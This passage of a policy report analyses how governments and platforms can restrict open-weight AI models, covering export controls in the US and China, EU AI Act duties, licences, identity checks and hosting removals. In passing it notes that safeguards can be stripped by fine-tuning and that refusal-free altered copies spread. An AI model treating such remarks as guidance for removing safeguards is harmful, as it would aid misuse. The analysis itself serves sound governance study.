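The data may be a bigger obstacle, because an attacker who wants to replace filtered knowledge needs accurate text about it. The WMDP datasets and tests, which are fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good training text could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take experts a lot of time to produce, and that dangerous text might be even harder to get. They say nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. If they are right, filtering stops most individuals and many small groups, but a state could easily afford to undo it.

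An attacker also has to defeat a safeguard only once, because a single altered copy can spread widely, as Tse and colleagues warn. Altered copies that no longer refuse requests have already spread this way. Restoring scientific knowledge that a model lacks is harder, and a group that had done so to build a weapon would have good reason to keep the result to itself.

Filtering training data is the strongest of these safeguards in biology, but the developer has to start it before training the model. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. The developer therefore has to decide what to filter out months before it can test how dangerous the model would be.

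## Export controls, licences and platform rules

A developer can choose to filter its training data or teach its model to refuse. Governments and the websites that distribute models can impose restrictions on developers that wouldn't choose them. They can act at four stages.

| Stage | What they can restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Sales of chips and rental of computing power | The American rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres |
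| Publication | Sending weights abroad or posting them online | China's draft rules of October 2026 |
| Hosting | Sites that distribute weights, and companies that run models for customers | A website removing a model |
| Use | Who may use a model, and for what | The American order of June 2026 on Claude Fable 5 |

A government has to control more people at each stage, from the few companies that can train a leading model to everyone who can run it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

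### Restricting computing power

American export rules limit which chips Chinese developers can buy, but the developers could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this loophole, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The rule took effect three days later. Some data centre operators that already serve Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the department will consider each request separately.

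The rule could slow the release of Chinese open-weight models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. If an American company developed a new ability at a random point in that cycle, the average wait for Moonshot's next release would rise from three months to at least six.

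These are forecasts, mostly from anonymous sources. Z.AI's GLM-5.5 was also behind schedule, but it was due in November, so a rule that began on 19 November can't have caused most of the delay. The effect will also differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips.

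This kind of control acts before a model exists, so copying can't get around it. But it does nothing about weights that are already public, and it is indiscriminate. A Chinese laboratory that wants to train a harmless translation model on a large scale faces the same obstacle as one that wants to train a hacking model. Data centre operators in other countries also lose customers.

Enforcement has also been inconsistent. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. On 23 November it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping supply China with restricted chips. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and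 remote access to them.

### The American exemption for published weights

The United States briefly restricted the export of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export category, 4E091, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes as covering the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting these weights to any country required a licence.

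An operation here is one addition or multiplication. For a language model, a common estimate of the total is:

operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. A model that used 500 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens would need about 10^26 operations.

The rule also applied to some weights produced abroad with chips based on American technology. It included an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

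Open-weight models were exempt from the rule, however much computing went into them. American export regulations don't cover "published" technology, meaning technology available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that this and two other exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. That is fair if the aim was to stop dangerous models from spreading, since a developer could avoid the rule by publishing its model's weights. But the rule would still have covered private transfers, such as a company copying secret weights to a data centre abroad.

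The exemption can penalise caution. A developer that posts its weights publicly does not need a licence, but one that gives them only to 100 vetted scientists abroad, under an agreement not to share them, may need one because it hasn't published them.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it had taken effect. The exemption for published technology is part of the general regulations, so it remained in force.

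The exemption of published material from export controls would be hard to remove entirely. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog links it to the First Amendment, which protects free access to information. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether it protects model weights, because people can read source code but can't learn much by reading billions of numbers. The government already excludes some published encryption software from the exemption. It could try a similar rule for weights that fail a safety test, but it would probably have to defend the rule in court.

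The order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 went much further than the 2025 rule, because it treated foreigners' access to a hosted model as an export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the government's letter referred to unspecified military-intelligence uses. The essay also suggests that Anthropic had a plausible argument that the exemption for widely distributed software covered its models.

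Export law was written for sales in which the seller, item and buyer are all known. Just Security argues that it is poorly suited to systems that generate unlimited answers for users who may be anonymous. The June order did not cover open-weight models.

### Congress and Chinese open models

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

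The committees compared the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers kept buying it after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model is harder to remove because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

The committees grouped their recommendations under five aims:

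- build an American alternative
- know which models companies are running
- share information about threats and strengthen defences
- impose costs on illicit extraction, meaning distillation without permission
- set lasting rules and work with allies

The first two aims mainly concern American users' dependence on China. They could help a bank discover that a supplier has built a Chinese model into its software, but they would not stop a criminal from using one. For example, rules about what American companies may install would not have prevented the breaches the committees describe. According to public reports they cite, someone breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

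The same objection applies to a ban, which the Trump administration was considering in July. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, argues that developers elsewhere would keep using Chinese models, which would put American researchers at a disadvantage. That disadvantage could be considerable. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

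A penalty for distillation would at least fall on the company that did the copying, but the American government would have to prove which company was behind thousands of false accounts. A penalty also can't remove what a model has already learned. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would affect Chinese companies sooner than limits on computing would, because companies use other models' outputs mostly to improve a model between major releases.

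American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any developer claiming this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. This would give companies an American open-weight option, but it would also put more capable weights into circulation, so the proposal's safety depends on how strict the tests are. The institute concedes that the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

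Congress has made the most progress on promoting American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on a bill to encourage their use and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The defence bill was still under negotiation at the start of December. A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both houses, meets in January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse.

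### China's draft export rules

China may restrict its own open models before the United States does. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence.

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

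- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten

Core technology includes the weights, source code and design. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the rule as applying only to models that were also trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger security or the economy. The law firms Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on important data as a separate reason for control. Their reading is more likely to be right because both firms worked through the draft entry by entry.

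The size test catches models that the operations test would miss. Many large models use only a small part of their network for each token, and the formula for operations counts only that part. For example, a hypothetical model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a tenth of the limit. If it used every parameter for every token, training would take about 5 × 10^26 operations, well over the limit.

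According to ChinaTalk (2026), which cites Epoch AI's estimates, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.

The ranking test is much vaguer. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or usage. The draft names no official ranking, and existing rankings often conflict.

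The size test's main weakness for dual-use models is that size has little to do with danger. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that caused the most alarm about hacking, falls below both numerical limits because no Z.AI model had 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test could still cover it, as could a separate entry that requires a licence for AI that is good at finding software flaws. Another entry would completely ban the export of certain technology for generating malicious code. It isn't clear when a general-purpose model that can also hack would fall under either entry.

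### Does posting weights count as an export?

The draft exempts technology that is already public, but an open-weight model is not public until its developer uploads it, so the exemption does not settle whether that first upload is an export.

Answers that China's Commerce Ministry gave to reporters suggest that open-sourcing counts as an export. The ministry lists it among the "technology exports" that would qualify for automatic licences, and a company wouldn't need a licence for something that wasn't an export. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the answers in Chinese.

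The temporary registration rules are less clear. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology in the draft, including exports already under way. The listed triggers are selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. The ministry can add others. Posting a file isn't on the list, but open-weight models come with a public licence that lets foreigners use them, which may count as licensing for use abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives licensing model weights as an example of what companies must register.

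Companies seem to be taking the cautious view. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTalk also notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing. The best reading is that the first upload of a covered model counts as an export, though the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) calls the scope of registration unsettled.

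Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would qualify as a controlled model under the rules on size alone, but Moonshot has already published its weights.

| What Moonshot might do | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leave K3's published weights online | No licence, because they are already public |
| Let foreigners use K3 through an API, website or app | No licence, because the technology stays with Moonshot |
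| Run an unpublished, improved K3 on its own cloud abroad | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
| Give that improved version to a foreign cloud company | An export that needs a licence |
| Publish the weights of an equally large successor | Probably an export, with an automatic licence |

The draft would therefore not recall K3, and it would do little to delay K3's successor if automatic licences work as the ministry promises. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state media outlet Global Times, says that such exports could proceed upon registration. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks it is unclear what this means in practice. He also warns that compliance could delay or prevent Chinese companies' partnerships with foreign cloud providers, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed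 AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

Requiring every large release to go through a licensing system would mainly give the government a formal decision it doesn't have now. Officials could then make licences less automatic. The ministry has used such a power over rare-earth technology. Its October 2025 announcement threatened penalties for anyone who disclosed controlled technology to the public without permission, according to Mondaq's *产品与技术监管"双管齐下"，中国稀土出口管制新规发布* (2025).

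Companies can also avoid the draft rules by rushing to release a model before the rules become final, or by limiting it to 1.9 trillion parameters. Future models may be too large for the second option, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still called it a proposal, though the firm may have written the article before the deadline. Only the registration requirement is in force.

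A final Chinese rule could restrict publication more effectively than an American one, because most leading open-weight developers are Chinese and have staff and offices within China's jurisdiction. It would not affect developers elsewhere or copies already outside China.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates a model's provider, usually its developer, if the provider offers the model in the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American and Chinese ones, so the largest Chinese models, trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, are above it but far below the other two.

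Below the threshold, providers of free, open-source models are excused from most of the required documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Above it, they lose the open-source exemption and have to:

- test the model, including with simulated attacks
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the authorities
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion

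These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider can do most of this before it publishes the weights. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, it has to protect the weights from theft only until it makes them public. The code also expects safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks, to a degree that depends on how the provider releases the model. No existing safeguard reliably withstands these attacks, so the provider of an open model needs evidence that the model would be acceptably safe even without its safeguards. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss is an example of how to get that evidence.

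Duties that continue after publication are harder to meet. A provider can't see what people do with the copies they hold, so it has to learn about incidents from users, researchers, hosting companies and journalists. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are open, the provider can only take down its own page, publish a warning and ask other sites to remove their copies.

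These duties mostly do not apply to someone who alters the model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a person who modifies a model as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, or about 7 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 2 × 10^25. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

The Act therefore mainly makes large companies test their models before release. It affects providers that want European customers, because they have business there to lose. A developer with no business in Europe could ignore the Act, and Europeans could still download its model from a foreign website.

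### Licences

A licence sets out what users may do with a model. The two most common open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use, including commercial use, and don't forbid harmful uses. The Manhattan Institute found that 81% of Chinese open-weight models with more than 20 billion parameters used one of these licences, compared with 29% of American models.

Other licences restrict use. The original licence for Stable Diffusion banned uses such as exploiting children, and required anyone who passed on the model to impose the same bans. Meta's Llama 4 licence doesn't allow people or companies based in the European Union to use the model directly. The House committees report that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, a condition that serves the developer's revenue rather than safety.

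A licence mostly deters companies with lawyers. Someone prepared to break into a hospital's network won't worry about breaching a model's terms, and the developer usually doesn't know who has a copy of the weights. Even if the developer can identify a user, it might have trouble in court, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. The burden falls on honest users, who may avoid a useful model because they aren't sure what a vague clause forbids.

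Someone abroad can distribute an altered copy of a model without its licence's bans on misuse. The bans are still worth including, because they take little effort to add and give a website or cloud company a clear reason to act against a customer.

### Identity checks on downloads

A developer can ask people to identify themselves before they download a model. Hugging Face, for example, lets developers collect users' contact details and approve each request by hand. Such checks stop people who want to remain anonymous only until an approved user shares the file, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA.

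Suppose that each approved user has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then:

| Approved users | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Identity checks suit a specialised biology model with 100 users much better than they suit a popular chatbot. Hiding a different mark in each user's copy would also discourage careless sharing, because the developer could trace a leaked copy to that user.

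Checks also exclude legitimate users. A student without a university email address or a scientist in a sanctioned country may be unable to pass. A nationality check is harder still, as Anthropic found in June.

### Removal by hosting sites

Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model that breaks the law or their own rules. Removal mostly stops casual users and works best in the first few hours, before many people have the file. At gpt-oss-120b's download rate, waiting one day would mean about 100,000 more downloads, although many of these are probably repeat downloads by automated systems.

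Altered copies of a model are much harder to find than exact ones. A site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Hugging Face lists more than 151,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. If it decided to remove one Qwen model and its altered versions, it would have to work out which of these were based on that model, and some uploaders might not say which model they started from.

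Removing a dangerous model from a platform can also keep safety researchers from studying it, and a mistaken removal can break software that depends on the model. Other websites, including those in countries that ignore the removal order, can keep offering the file.

When a model is very large, governments can intervene more effectively through the companies that run it for customers. Most people who want to use Kimi K3, for example, have to rent computing power. Governments could require hosts to verify their customers, watch for signs of hacking and close abusive accounts. This would restore some of the monitoring that a developer gives up when it publishes weights, without depriving honest users of the model.

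Identity checks on customers who rent machines would stop attackers who need those machines and can't hide who they are, but not a state or a gang that uses stolen cloud accounts. Because the weights are public, a host in another country could offer the same model without the checks. The American rule on overseas data centres doesn't solve this, because it covers what Chinese companies rent, not what criminals rent to run a finished model. The checks also wouldn't affect smaller models that can run on a home computer.
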